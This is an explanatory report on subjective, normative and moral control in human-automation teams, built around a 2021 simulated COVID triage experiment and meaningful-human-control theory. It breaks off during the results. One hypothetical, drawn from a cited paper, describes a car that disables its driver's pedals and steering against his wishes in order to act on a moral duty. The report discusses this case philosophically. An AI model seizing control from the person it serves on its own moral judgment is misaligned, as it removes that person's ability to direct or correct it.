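# Subjective, normative and moral control in human-automation teams

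## What does it mean for a person to control an automated system?

A physician and a triage program together assign scarce hospital beds during a pandemic. Researchers call them a human-agent team, which means one or more people and one or more automated systems that share a task and can each affect the outcome. Such teams have been studied by experimental psychologists, philosophers of responsibility, and human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines. Much of their work concerns the sense in which the person controls what the team does.

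Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research institute TNO, built a simulation of such a hospital. The person who plays the physician has three intensive care beds, six ward beds and unlimited places for treatment at home. Patients arrive quickly, and more are severely ill than the intensive care unit can hold. In one version of the task, the program advises and the physician decides. In another, the physician hands some of the patients to the program. In a third, the physician instructs the program beforehand and it then triages everyone. The physician is formally in charge in all three versions, but being in control could mean feeling in control, keeping the team within the hospital's guidelines, or making the team act on the physician's own moral values. The researchers named these subjective, normative and moral control. All three rest on an older, more basic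 idea of control.

### A thermostat and a supervisor

*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) defines controlling something as bringing it to a predetermined state and actively holding it there against disturbances. A thermostat does this with temperature. Its sensor measures the air, a comparator subtracts the reading from the set temperature, and the difference drives the heating. When someone opens a window, the reading falls, the difference grows and the heating runs harder until the room is back near the set temperature. The thermostat does this without having to predict the disturbance. Powers applied the same idea to people. He pointed out that engineers in the 1930s built automatic controllers by studying what human operators did, so he did not consider the idea a machine metaphor for people.

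Perceptual Control Theory is Powers's general account of behaviour as control of this kind. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, derive an equation for the state in which the loop settles. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

p = (G × r + d) / (1 + G)

Here p is the perceived value (the sensor's reading), r is the reference value (the dial setting), and d is the reading that outside conditions alone would produce. G is the loop gain, or how strongly the system's output affects its own input. Suppose the dial is set to 20 degrees and the room would be at 5 degrees without heating. The room settles at 19.85 degrees with a gain of 99 and at 12.5 with a gain of 1. With a gain of zero, it stays at 5 whatever the dial setting. Control therefore varies in strength, and there is none when the system's actions have no effect on what it measures.

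A control system also holds steady only what it senses. A thermostat right above a radiator will keep the air there at 20 degrees while the rest of the room goes cold. Powers and his co-authors think people work in the same way. In one of their demonstrations, a participant uses a computer mouse to steer a white dot around a red rectangle, while the software transforms the movement so that the hand travels in an almost perfect circle. Participants believe they are moving the mouse along a rectangle, and Powers and colleagues report that this impression persists even when participants know about the transformation. They control the path of the dot on the screen, and move their hand in whatever way keeps the dot on that path.

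A supervisor adds a second loop around the first. In the theory's hierarchy, higher-level systems act by setting the reference values of lower ones, and a physician who instructs a triage program does much the same. The program assigns beds by its current priorities. The physician watches the results and changes the priorities when the results drift from what the physician wants, perhaps because of a surge of patients or a batch of faulty tests. This outer loop works only if the physician can see what matters and new instructions change the assignments in time. A physician whose screen shows only the number of free beds can control occupancy but cannot use the screen to make sure that the sickest patients get beds.

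Van den Bosch and colleagues adopt this notion of control for human-agent teams: reaching one's goals despite disturbances that would otherwise prevent it. It is a good starting point, but it leaves out blame and what control feels like to the person who has it. A thermostat, for example, has control in this sense, but nobody holds it responsible when a room gets cold.

### Actual and perceived control

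In some office buildings, the thermostat on the wall isn't connected to anything. A worker turns it up, hears a fan and feels better. The worker genuinely feels in control, even though their gain in the equation is zero.

Psychologists have described this split under many names. Skinner (1996), in *A guide to constructs of control*, sorted more than 100 terms using two distinctions. The first separates objective control, subjective control and experiences of control, which are roughly what a person can bring about, what they believe they can bring about, and what they go through while trying. The second separates the agents, means and ends of control. In the hospital, the agent is the physician, the means are instructions and overrides, and the end is a sensible allocation of beds. A physician may doubt that they can work the override, or may doubt that the override changes anything. The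 first doubt calls for training and the second for a different program.

Actual control, which Skinner calls objective control, is the difference a person's choices can make to the outcome, whatever the person feels. Comparing two probabilities gives a rough measure of it. Suppose severely ill patients get an intensive care bed in 90 of 100 cases when the physician requests one, and in 30 of 100 when the physician does not. The request makes a difference of 60 percentage points. If they get a bed in 90 of 100 cases either way, the physician has no actual control over that decision, even though nine in ten requests appear to succeed.

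Perceived control is how much control a person believes they have. Walen, in the encyclopedia entry *Control, Perceived*, divides it into beliefs about contingency (whether anyone's actions can affect the outcome) and competence (whether one's own actions can), and concludes that it shapes behaviour and emotion more strongly than actual control does. People also differ in their locus of control, the general belief that events follow mainly from one's own actions (internal) or from outside forces such as luck and powerful others (external). Two physicians with the same program and the same override button may therefore report having quite different amounts of control.

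Perceived control can differ from objective control. In an experiment on stress, *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions* compares people who could control an unpleasant stimulus with people who could not. Of those without objective control, 52.5% fell into the class with low perceived control, while the other 47.5% perceived a medium or rising amount. In the group with objective control, only eight people fell into the low class, and they had done worse at the task, so they really did have little control over the stimulus. Perception therefore matched reality fairly well where people had control, but poorly where they did not. An unpleasant stimulus is very different from a hospital program, but this asymmetry is a reason for caution about any measure of control that relies on asking people. The same caution applies to the sense of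 agency, the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world.

### What automation changes

A person using a hand tool controls every movement. Automation lets the person act at some other point, and the choice of point matters a great deal.

The physician may approve each recommendation before it takes effect, so that nothing happens without a human decision. This arrangement is less safe than it looks if the program is the physician's only source of information, because the physician then has little basis for refusing. Van den Bosch and colleagues add that having to approve everything when time is short can overload the person until they lose control. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, note that a person can have full authority to override a system and still have only a minor effect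 on how likely the various outcomes are, because of how the automation and its environment behave.

Or the physician may only monitor the system, stepping in when something looks wrong. Douer and Meyer call this supervisory control, in which the person sets high-level goals and intervenes if necessary. They distinguish it from shared control, in which the person and the system make each decision together. Monitoring depends on the person keeping up, but Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* that many systems process data faster than anyone can responsibly intervene, and that even their designers may struggle to explain a particular output.

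Giving instructions in advance lets a person make decisions at a calmer moment. The physician sets the priorities the evening before, and the program applies them all night. The weakness is that the instructions may not cover cases nobody foresaw. If they favour younger patients over older ones and fit patients over unfit ones, they don't make clear whether a fit old woman or an unfit young man should come first, and the program has to rank the two without clear guidance.

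Driving is an example in which the person does nothing until the system needs help. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) summarises the standard scale of driving automation, which runs from full human control at level 0, through shared control at levels 1 and 2 and supervised autonomy at level 3, to levels 4 and 5, at which the system does all the driving. Even a skilled driver who must take over from a partly automated car may have too little time to react. The number of decisions a person makes is therefore a poor guide to how much control they actually have. For example, a physician who clicks "approve" 200 times in a shift can have less control than a colleague who wrote careful instructions the day before and has not intervened since.

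### Meaningful human control

The prospect of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, made human control a political issue. Abbink and colleagues credit the British organisation Article 36 with popularising the phrase "meaningful human control" in a series of policy papers from 2013 onwards. The campaigners objected both to the use of force without any human control and to token control, where a person presses a fire button whenever a computer signals, without understanding the situation. Many states liked the phrase because it left room for some autonomy in weapons, made sense to people without technical training, and let diplomats avoid the old dispute over how to define autonomy. It remained unclear what the phrase required in practice.

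*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential answer. It builds on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper allows that mechanism to include machines and derives two necessary conditions for human control.

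Tracking requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. One example of failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It made no errors, but someone then discovered that it relied on snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky on snow a wolf. A triage program could fail in the same way. If it prioritized severely ill patients only because they usually arrive by ambulance, it would make good decisions about those patients but could fail to prioritize a severely ill patient who walked in.

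Tracing is the condition that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it and who properly understands both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. For example, a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision avoidance system ought to check before take-off that the cockpit will allow the right action in an emergency. If the pilot skips the check and later cannot prevent a collision, responsibility traces back to the skipped check. If a design failure made the check impossible, responsibility traces back to the designers. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commander's business, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

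Neither condition requires that the reasons be those of the person operating the system. A system can track the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers, so a triage program might be under meaningful human control while the physician on duty has almost no control over it. Meaningful human control also doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, and is guilty for that reason. The definition also depends on which reasons count as "relevant". Two people can accept it and still disagree about whether age is a relevant reason in triage, and so about whether a given program tracks what it should. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti et al., 2021), which builds on the two conditions, acknowledges the complaint that the concept is ill defined and gives engineers little guidance.

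According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, classic control theory stresses the causal link between controller and system, whereas tracking stresses how closely the system's behaviour varies with its controller's reasons. The contrast seems overdrawn, because the temperature in a thermostat with high gain varies with the dial, which is a simple form of tracking. The philosophers add that the system must track human moral reasons in particular. With tracing, they also require a person who can answer for the result, and Powers's equation has no term for such a person.

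### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose a nurse mistakenly records a man's severe symptoms as moderate. The triage program recommends treatment at home, the physician approves the recommendation within seconds, and the man dies. Douer and Meyer distinguish role, causal, legal and moral responsibility, and how responsible the physician seems depends on which kind we consider.

Role responsibility comes from a person's assigned duties. The hospital put this physician in charge of admissions, so the physician had role responsibility from the start of the shift and would have had it even if the man had lived.

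Causal responsibility is the physician's actual contribution to the death. If the screen also showed a dangerously low oxygen level and one click would have reversed the decision, the approval contributed a lot. If the screen showed only the nurse's mistaken entry, nearly any physician would have approved, and the entry and the screen designer's choices explain most of the death.

Legal responsibility depends on the law that applies. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that some forms, such as strict liability, require only a fairly simple causal connection, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court might therefore award damages for the man's death without anyone being guilty of a crime. Douer and Meyer warn that the law may also hold a person fully responsible even if they had little power to prevent the harm.

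The physician is morally responsible if it is fitting to blame them. A physician who had only a few seconds to act and no sign of trouble has a strong excuse, but one who had stopped reading the screen an hour earlier does not. Neither does one who knew before the shift that the screen hid oxygen levels and accepted this.

Without the override button, the physician has the same role but makes almost no causal contribution. Human factors researchers call a duty without the authority to carry it out a responsibility-authority double bind. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would treat it as a design fault, because they think a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, the hospital must either restore the button or stop holding the physician accountable for the program's decisions.

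## What are subjective, normative and moral control?

Suppose the hospital restores the override button. The physician can now change the program's decisions, and may want to for different reasons. Van den Bosch and colleagues start from these reasons. They accept that designers and organisations also affect how much control people have, but consider only the person who leads the team while it works. Following Powers, they assume that people act to reach their own goals. They attribute three intentions to the team leader, each with its own kind of control: protecting what the leader values, meeting an outside authority's requirements, and acting morally.

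### The three definitions

Subjective control is the control a person experiences over what the team decides and does. It is meant to keep the team from violating the values the person wants to protect. The person's own experience is the only standard, so a physician who feels in control has subjective control even if the override button doesn't work. Van den Bosch and colleagues propose assessing it by showing the team leader key moments of the task afterwards and asking whether they had enough time to monitor the team, whether they had the information and skills to understand it, and whether they are content with its decisions.

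People's sense of control depends partly on what they can see of the system. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual mission with robots. They said that not knowing what a robot was doing out of sight made them feel less in control.

The definition doesn't fully match the intention, because a physician who wants to protect patients needs the power to do so, and feeling powerful isn't enough.

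Normative control is the person's power to make the team comply with rules issued by an outside authority, whether or not the person agrees with them. A physician has to keep the team within medical guidelines, and a military commander has to keep it within the rules of engagement. To assess normative control, a supervisor or expert who represents the authority can check the team's decisions against the guidelines.

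Van den Bosch and colleagues give two reasons for leaving this task to people. Guidelines contain terms that call for judgement, for example to decide whether an opponent's act is hostile or a treatment is proportionate to its risks. People, unlike robots, are also legal persons, so others can hold them accountable for what the team does.

"Normative control" also has other meanings. Organisation theorists use it for managing employees through values, so that staff come to want what the company wants. *What Makes Creation Human* (2026) reports a distinction between causal control, the technical ability to intervene in a system, and normative control, which requires a competent authority to intervene in an informed and justified way. A physician who enforces the guidelines without understanding the case would lack normative control in that sense but could have it in the sense used in this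 report.

Moral control is the person's power to make the team act in line with that person's moral values. Although the standard is personal, the person can be wrong about whether the team meets it. A physician who wants rich and poor patients treated alike may be content with a program that, unknown to them, sends more of the poor ones home. Evidence of moral control therefore requires a record of both the person's values and the team's decisions. The values are harder to record because nobody can look them up as they would a written guideline.

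Van den Bosch and colleagues present moral control as a complement to normative control, since guidelines rarely settle every case. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell an example from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are firing from the roof of a small apartment building, and the soldiers don't know whether there are civilians inside. They can destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. The ethics of war requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep harm to civilians proportionate to the military objective, but neither principle helps them much in choosing, so they have to rely on their own values.

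Personal values can also conflict with a clear guideline. In the triage experiment, if a participant had said that age or profession should matter, the program used the participant's view of that factor instead of following the guidelines. For example, it favoured older patients if the participant wanted them to come first.

### Four invented cases

The following cases are hypothetical. Each physician works under a rule from the official Dutch guidelines that gives a health worker infected on duty priority over an otherwise similar patient.

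Eva adjusts the program's priorities every hour, and the screen confirms each change. Because of a software fault, the changes have no effect, and the program assigns beds in order of arrival. Eva sees only that patients are moving through the department quickly, and she goes home satisfied.

Daan thinks a patient's job should never matter. An infected nurse and an equally ill cleaner both need the last bed. Daan tells the program to apply the guideline. The nurse gets the bed, and Daan sleeps badly.

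Noor shares Daan's view, uses the same program and faces the same choice. She tells the program to ignore occupation and draw lots, and the cleaner wins. Noor is sure she did the right thing, but the hospital's auditor records a violation.

Bram agrees with the guideline. His screen freezes at the start of the shift, and he spends the night unable to see or change anything, convinced that patients are suffering as a result. The program happens to be using settings that match both the guideline and his own values.

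| Physician | Feels in control | Can change the assignments | Team follows the guideline | Team acts on the physician's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Yes | No | No | No |
| Daan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bram | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A person can feel in control when everything else is missing, as Eva did, or get perfect results without feeling in control, as Bram did. Anyone who judged by results alone would credit Bram with both normative and moral control, although he controlled nothing.

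Daan and Noor are harder to classify. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe moral control as a capacity, but also as something people have once they succeed in making the system act on their values. If success is required, Daan had no moral control. But the program would have drawn lots for him too if he had asked, so it makes more sense to treat moral control as a power that he had and chose not to use. He then can't excuse himself by saying that the program left him no choice.

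Daan may also reply that physicians should obey the rules their profession has agreed on, even rules they would have voted against. If he believes this, he did act on his own values, and the last column of his row should read "yes". A questionnaire about which patients deserve priority would miss this value, because it concerns following rules.

### One experience and one power

Daan and Noor gave their instructions to the same program through the same menu. An observer who didn't know the guideline or what each of them believed was right couldn't tell who was exercising normative control and who was exercising moral control. This suggests that subjective control is an experience, while normative and moral control are a single power with two standards for judging how a person uses it.

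That is mostly right, but being able to bring about one result doesn't always mean being able to bring about another. Suppose the hospital updates the program so that it rejects any instruction that breaks the guidelines. Daan can still do everything he did before, but Noor loses moral control whenever her conscience conflicts with the guidelines. Suppose instead that the program accepts any instruction but has no record of where patients caught the virus. Noor can still tell it to ignore occupation, but Daan can no longer enforce the rule about health workers infected on duty.

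Normative and moral control are therefore the same kind of power, but one system can provide much of one and little of the other, which justifies assessing them separately. Subjective control isn't a power, and no amount of it constitutes normative or moral control.

The boundaries have also changed over time. In 2023, Van Diggelen and colleagues proposed a different set of three measures: experienced control, moral ability and values evaluation. Moral ability meant having enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to make the right decisions. The 2025 scheme uses similar questions about time, information and skill as evidence of subjective control. Values evaluation meant asking team members in hindsight whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate. The 2025 scheme also puts a very similar question, about contentment with the decisions, under subjective control.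 The 2023 set had no separate measure of compliance with an authority's rules. These changes suggest that the 2025 scheme is one convenient division among several.

Van den Bosch and colleagues write that the three components aren't independent goals and that all of them influence a person's thinking at the same time, in complicated ways. For example, having to enforce a rule he rejects may well make Daan feel less in control. They also concede that the components may not cover every aspect of meaningful human control, and they repeat after their experiment that the measures are not complete. They do consider all three components necessary, though this is open to doubt for moral control.

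### Personal values and relevant reasons

Van den Bosch and colleagues derive moral control from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which is about relevant human moral reasons. By the end of the same discussion, they use the personal moral values of whoever leads the team as the standard instead. This narrows the condition from everyone whose reasons are relevant to one person, and it admits any value that person holds, even an irrelevant one.

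The example of a prejudiced operator shows how much this matters. The triage program gave each patient 1, 2 or 3 points for mild, moderate or severe symptoms, then added the average of five values, each between −1 and +1, for age, profession, fitness, gender and marital status. A score of at least 3 meant intensive care, a score of at least 2 but below 3 meant a ward bed, and anything lower meant treatment at home. If no bed of the right kind was free, the patient got the next level of care down.

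Suppose an operator believes that women deserve care more than men. A woman and a man both have moderate symptoms, and their other characteristics add nothing to their scores. Her gender counts as +1 and his as −1, so she scores 2 + 1/5 = 2.2 and he scores 2 − 1/5 = 1.8. She gets a ward bed and he goes home. With severe symptoms, they would score 3.2 and 2.8, so she would go to intensive care and he would go to the ward. Van den Bosch and colleagues include a preference for women over men in their own worked example, only to illustrate the calculation.

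The operator has excellent moral control, because the program does exactly what the operator's values require. But the program fails the tracking condition, unless being a man is a relevant reason for getting less care. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) points out that tracking is not value neutral, since a design has to reflect the relevant principles, norms and values. Moral control is value neutral, because it measures how well the team's behaviour reflects the operator's values, even if those values are prejudices.

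Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which really count in favour of the action. Normative reasons need not come from any official norm. The operator's contempt for men is only a motivating reason. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an argument that meaningful human control requires a system to track normative reasons. On this view, a system that responds only to what moves its user is not under meaningful human control.

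An operator may sincerely think a prejudice is a moral value. A defender of moral control could say that it isn't one, but a procedure that records what people say about their values would still record the prejudice as a value. Normative control could help, since decent guidelines would rule out a preference for women, but only if the authority doesn't share the prejudice. If the guidelines also put women first, the operator could have full subjective, normative and moral control of a team that treats men unfairly.

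Conversely, if the hospital rebuilt the program to disregard the operator's preference, the operator would lose moral control but the tracking would improve. Meaningful human control therefore does not require the operator to have moral control, though it may still be worth having, especially when the operator's conscience is better than the rules.

### Proximal and distal reasons

Even a single person has many reasons for an action. A driver who steers right may want to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange such reasons on a scale by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now, are simple and close to the action. Distal reasons, such as a plan to get home safely, are more general and usually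 reach further ahead. Values, social norms and laws are more distal still, and often belong to people other than the driver.

Only the order matters, not the time in minutes. If someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, the vehicle may respond 14 minutes later, but the intention to steer is still the most proximal reason for what it does.

A system can track proximal reasons well and distal ones badly. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise, and the driver died. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time, so it responded to his proximal intentions. But it couldn't act on his distal intention to arrive safely, because it detected neither the lorry nor the fact that he wasn't ready to take over. They conclude that more human intervention does not always bring more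 meaningful human control, and that better automation sometimes does. A triage program has the same weakness if it carries out every hurried click but the night's assignments as a whole conflict with the physician's values.

As an illustration, they suggest a simple policy for resolving conflicts, in which the system responds to the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their first story, Lucy insists on driving herself home in dense fog. The car lets her drive, but it steers around a wreck she hasn't seen, because driving straight on would defeat her own plan to get home safely.

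In the second story, John reaches the same wreck on autopilot. He knows he has a duty to stop and help, but he is tired and tries to accelerate away. The car disables the pedals and steering wheel, pulls over and calls the emergency services. John has lost control of the car in every ordinary sense. But moral control concerns a person's values rather than their wishes, and the car's behaviour fulfils a legal duty and matches a moral value that John accepts. Like Bram, he did nothing to bring this about, but unlike Bram, he fought against it.

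It is unclear what the policy implies for Daan and Noor. A click that assigns a bed is proximal, but a physician's moral values and a hospital's guidelines are both towards the distal end of the scale. If official rules count as more distal than a physician's conscience, the program should follow the guideline and overrule Noor. A different policy would give the individual user more discretion. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't choose between these policies. They write that it "remains a normative question" which reasons a particular system should track, and that reasonable people may disagree about it.

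In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) reports interviews in which experts explained how automated vehicles should behave in ethically ambiguous everyday traffic. The experts' reasons ranged from norms to strategy, tactics and vehicle handling, and several often applied at once. Suryana adds that designers need a way to identify the relevant people before a vehicle can respond to their reasons.

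### How differently experts describe control

If subjective, normative and moral control are an incomplete list, specialists might know what is missing. For *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems using repertory grids*, van Diggelen (2025) and two co-authors interviewed twelve experts from Australia and the Netherlands, all with more than ten years of experience. Four worked in human factors, four in engineering and artificial intelligence, three in philosophy and one in the military.

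A repertory grid is an interview method that reveals the categories people use without supplying them in advance. The interviewers described eight systems, including an ordinary car, a remotely piloted Reaper drone, a small drone that hunts a person by face, and an agent that spreads disinformation on social media. They presented three systems at a time and asked which two were alike in terms of control and different from the third. An expert might answer that a human can control two of them continuously but can only set the third in advance. "Timing of control" would become one of that expert's constructs, and the expert would rate all eight systems on it from 1 to 5.

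The experts produced 156 constructs. The researchers grouped similar ones and found 17 that at least two experts shared and 26 that only one had mentioned. They set the rest aside as unclear. No construct came up in all twelve interviews. To measure the overlap, the researchers divided the number of constructs each pair of experts shared by the number that either had used. The average was 0.1755, which is about what two experts would score if they each named ten constructs and had three in common.

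The experts also disagreed when they used the same word. Their ratings differed most on whether a system was part of the team, followed by trust, moral sensitivity and the need for training. They agreed much more closely on how heavily regulated each system was. This is consistent with outside rules being easier to identify than moral considerations, but each comparison is based on only a handful of constructs.

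The interviewers also asked everyone to rate how morally permissible the systems were. The disinformation agent had the worst average rating and the face-hunting drone the second worst, but opinions varied widely. Some experts thought a robot that took spoken-style instructions, as a teammate would, was more acceptable because it kept people closely involved. Others thought such loose instructions could hide the immorality of what the robot then did.

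Some of the shared constructs suggest additions to the three kinds of control, such as whether a person can still abort an action and how much they know about the situation. None of the 17 is about whether the operator feels in control or about the operator's own values. This is weak evidence against the scheme of Van den Bosch and colleagues, because the interviewers asked how the systems differed, and feelings and values vary more between operators than between machines. The researchers also grouped the constructs by hand and acknowledge that they may have misread some of them. They don't compare the professions. The twelve participants included one military expert and three philosophers, so the study can't show whether the disagreement is between disciplines or just between individuals.

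## How were the three kinds of control measured, and what was found?

The experts in those interviews compared systems on paper. In their triage experiment, Van den Bosch and colleagues had participants work with a program and then tried to measure how much control the participants had. They wanted measures that were easy to collect, were sensitive to differences between team designs, and each addressed a different aspect of control.

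### Four rounds of triage

The researchers ran the experiment in February 2021, during the second wave of COVID-19. Dutch hospitals feared "code black", the point at which they could no longer give every patient normal care, but they never reached it. The government had drawn up a protocol for that situation, for choosing between patients on non-medical grounds. The protocol caused a heated public debate, which the researchers hoped would help participants take the task seriously.

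The 21 participants were aged 19 to 47. All had higher education and an affinity with technology, and none studied or worked in medicine. Each played the physician in four rounds of 16 patients. Each round had nine hospital beds, so at least seven patients had to go home unless a bed became free. Participants expected between 12 and 20 patients. The patients arrived at irregular intervals and could get worse or die while they waited.

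A card for each patient showed a computer-generated face, a short story and the patient's symptoms, fitness, age, gender, marital status and profession. Participants also had a printed copy of the guidelines, which simplified the official Dutch ones. They were told to follow the guidelines as closely as possible and to use their own judgement where the guidelines didn't settle the matter.

Everyone began with a solo round. The other three rounds followed in random order:

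- In the advice round, the program showed statistics about earlier patients and recommended a treatment, and the participant decided. The experimenters warned that the advice could contain errors.
- In the divided round, the participant handed some of the patients to the program. The program returned patients whose scores were within half a point of each other. It also alerted the participant when it couldn't give a patient the level of care it had calculated, so that the participant could take over.
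- In the instructed round, the program triaged all 16 patients using instructions from the participant, who could not intervene.

This schedule makes the rounds harder to compare. Participants had practised on 16 patients before they worked with any program, so they might have done better in the later rounds even without one. Each round also had its own series of patients, which was the same for every participant. The researchers made the four series similar, but if the patients in the divided round were easier to place, that design would look better than it is. Randomising the order of the rounds doesn't solve this.

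### How the researchers scored control

To measure subjective control, the researchers asked participants after each round to rate how far four statements applied to them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements covered difficulty keeping an overview of patients and beds, time pressure, whether participants had made appropriate decisions for most patients, and whether those decisions had led to a good distribution of care. Participants also saw four randomly chosen patients again and rated how content they were with the decision about each.

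The four triage statements are about workload and results, which are related to control but can change when control does not. None of them mentions control. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) asked about it directly in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, where drivers in a simulator rated the statement "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle".

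For example, suppose a participant in the solo round is rushed and loses track of the beds but thinks she chose well. If a higher score always means more control, she might score 2, 2, 4 and 4, which averages 3. In the instructed round she has nothing to do, so she feels no time pressure and can easily follow what is happening, but she dislikes the result. She might now score 4, 4, 2 and 2, which also averages 3. Her score for subjective control is the same in both rounds, even though she made every decision in the solo round and none in the instructed round.

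To measure normative control, the researchers consulted an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years of experience. For each of the 64 patient cards, he judged whether intensive care, the ward and home treatment would each comply with the guidelines. He made these 192 judgements in about three hours. A participant's score for a round was the share of the 16 decisions that the nurse had judged compliant.

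The nurse didn't consider how many beds were free. If he thought six patients in a series needed intensive care, with only three beds there, at least three of those decisions would count as violations, so the highest possible score would be 13 out of 16, or 81%. The researchers don't report the highest possible score for each of their four series.

To measure moral control, the researchers recorded each participant's values after the solo round. They asked whether age should play a role when intensive care beds are scarce. Participants who said yes then chose whether people under 60 should be more or less eligible than people over 60. Similar pairs of questions covered gender, marital status and profession. The program for the divided and instructed rounds used these answers directly, so each participant worked with a personal version of it.

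The researchers then scored each triage decision +1 if it was consistent with the participant's values, −1 if inconsistent and 0 if unrelated. For example, if a participant wanted married patients to have priority, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, to the ward 0 and to home treatment −1. The moral score for a round was the average score of its 16 decisions.

The questionnaire also measured moral load, the effort people put into considering and applying moral principles. Four statements covered whether participants felt responsible for the patients' well-being, had to choose where the guidelines were inconclusive, made choices they would be reluctant to make in real life, and felt uncomfortable with some of their choices. The researchers didn't define moral load as a kind of control, but it became important when they interpreted their results.

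### Two patients and two sets of values

Under the program's scoring rule, severely ill patients start with exactly the score needed for intensive care, and moderately ill patients with exactly the score needed for the ward. They qualify for that level of care if the values for their five other characteristics add up to zero or more, and drop one level if the sum is negative, so a small change in the values can decide where a patient goes. Patients move up a level only if they have the maximum value on all five characteristics.

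Van den Bosch and colleagues illustrate the rule with two patients who both have moderate symptoms and low fitness: a single male librarian aged 28 and a married woman of 62 who works as a nurse in a nursing home. The participant in their example gives priority to older patients, women, married people and care workers.

A participant without any of these preferences would get a different result, because the program would use the guideline values for age and profession and leave out gender and marital status. The guidelines give +0.5 to patients aged 21 to 40, −0.5 to those aged 61 to 80, and +1 to health workers who caught the virus on duty. The table shows both calculations, assuming that the nurse caught the virus outside work.

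| | Librarian, with preferences | Nurse, with preferences | Librarian, no preferences | Nurse, no preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Profession | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitness | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gender | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marital status | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | −4 | +3 | 0 | −1 |
| Score (2 + sum ÷ 5) | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Treatment | Home | Ward | Ward | Home |

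Under the guideline values, the librarian gets a ward bed and the nurse goes home. The participant's preferences reverse this decision. If the nurse had caught the virus on duty, she would also have got 2.0 under the guideline values, and both patients would have qualified for the ward.

The preferences also affect whether the participant or the program decides. In the divided round, the program would return both patients to a participant without preferences, because the patients' scores differ by only 0.2. For the participant in the example, the difference is 1.4, so the program would place both patients itself. A few answers to a short questionnaire would have kept this participant from looking at the two cases.

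### Results

| Measure | Significant difference between rounds? | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Four control statements | No | No clear pattern |
| Contentment with decisions | No | Lowest average in the instructed round |
| Compliance with guidelines | Yes | Highest in the divided round, lowest in the solo round |
| Moral score | No | Close to zero in every round |
| Moral load | Yes | Lowest in the instructed round |
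| Liking and believability | Yes | Lowest in the instructed round |

The researchers compared the ratings of felt control with a Friedman test, which ranks each participant's rounds and checks whether some consistently rank higher. The result (a chi-square of 6.17 with three degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, meaning that differences at least this large would occur about one time in ten if the rounds felt the same. This is not significant by the usual standard of one in twenty, but the test included only 19 people, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

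The p-value for contentment was about 0.29. Van den Bosch and colleagues take the average rating of 3.1 as a sign that participants felt in control of the team's decisions. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, as it did for the control statements, 3.1 is barely above the midpoint. People can also be content with decisions they had no part in.

Compliance with the guidelines averaged 54% and clearly differed between rounds. It was highest in the divided round, followed by the advice round, and lowest in the instructed and solo rounds, which did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers conclude that teams comply best when the human has the final word, directly or by dividing the work. But participants also had the final word in the solo round, where they made every decision themselves and complied no better than the program did without them. Practice, differences between the patients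 or the program's help could each explain their higher compliance in the advice and divided rounds.

The low compliance in the instructed round is also hard to interpret. The program put participants' views on age and profession ahead of the guidelines, so some violations may have come from following their wishes. Such decisions would count against normative control and in favour of moral control.

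A simulated health model estimated how many patients were still alive a day later. The advice and divided rounds had the most survivors. The researchers don't claim that the model is medically valid, and the comparison has the same problems with practice and patient series.

The average moral scores were −0.02 in the solo round, 0.12 in the advice round, −0.22 in the divided round and −0.14 in the instructed round. They did not differ significantly from zero or from each other. This is especially surprising for the instructed round, where the program applied the participant's stated values to every patient. If the score measured whether the team acted on those values, it should have been positive in that round for anyone who had stated a preference.

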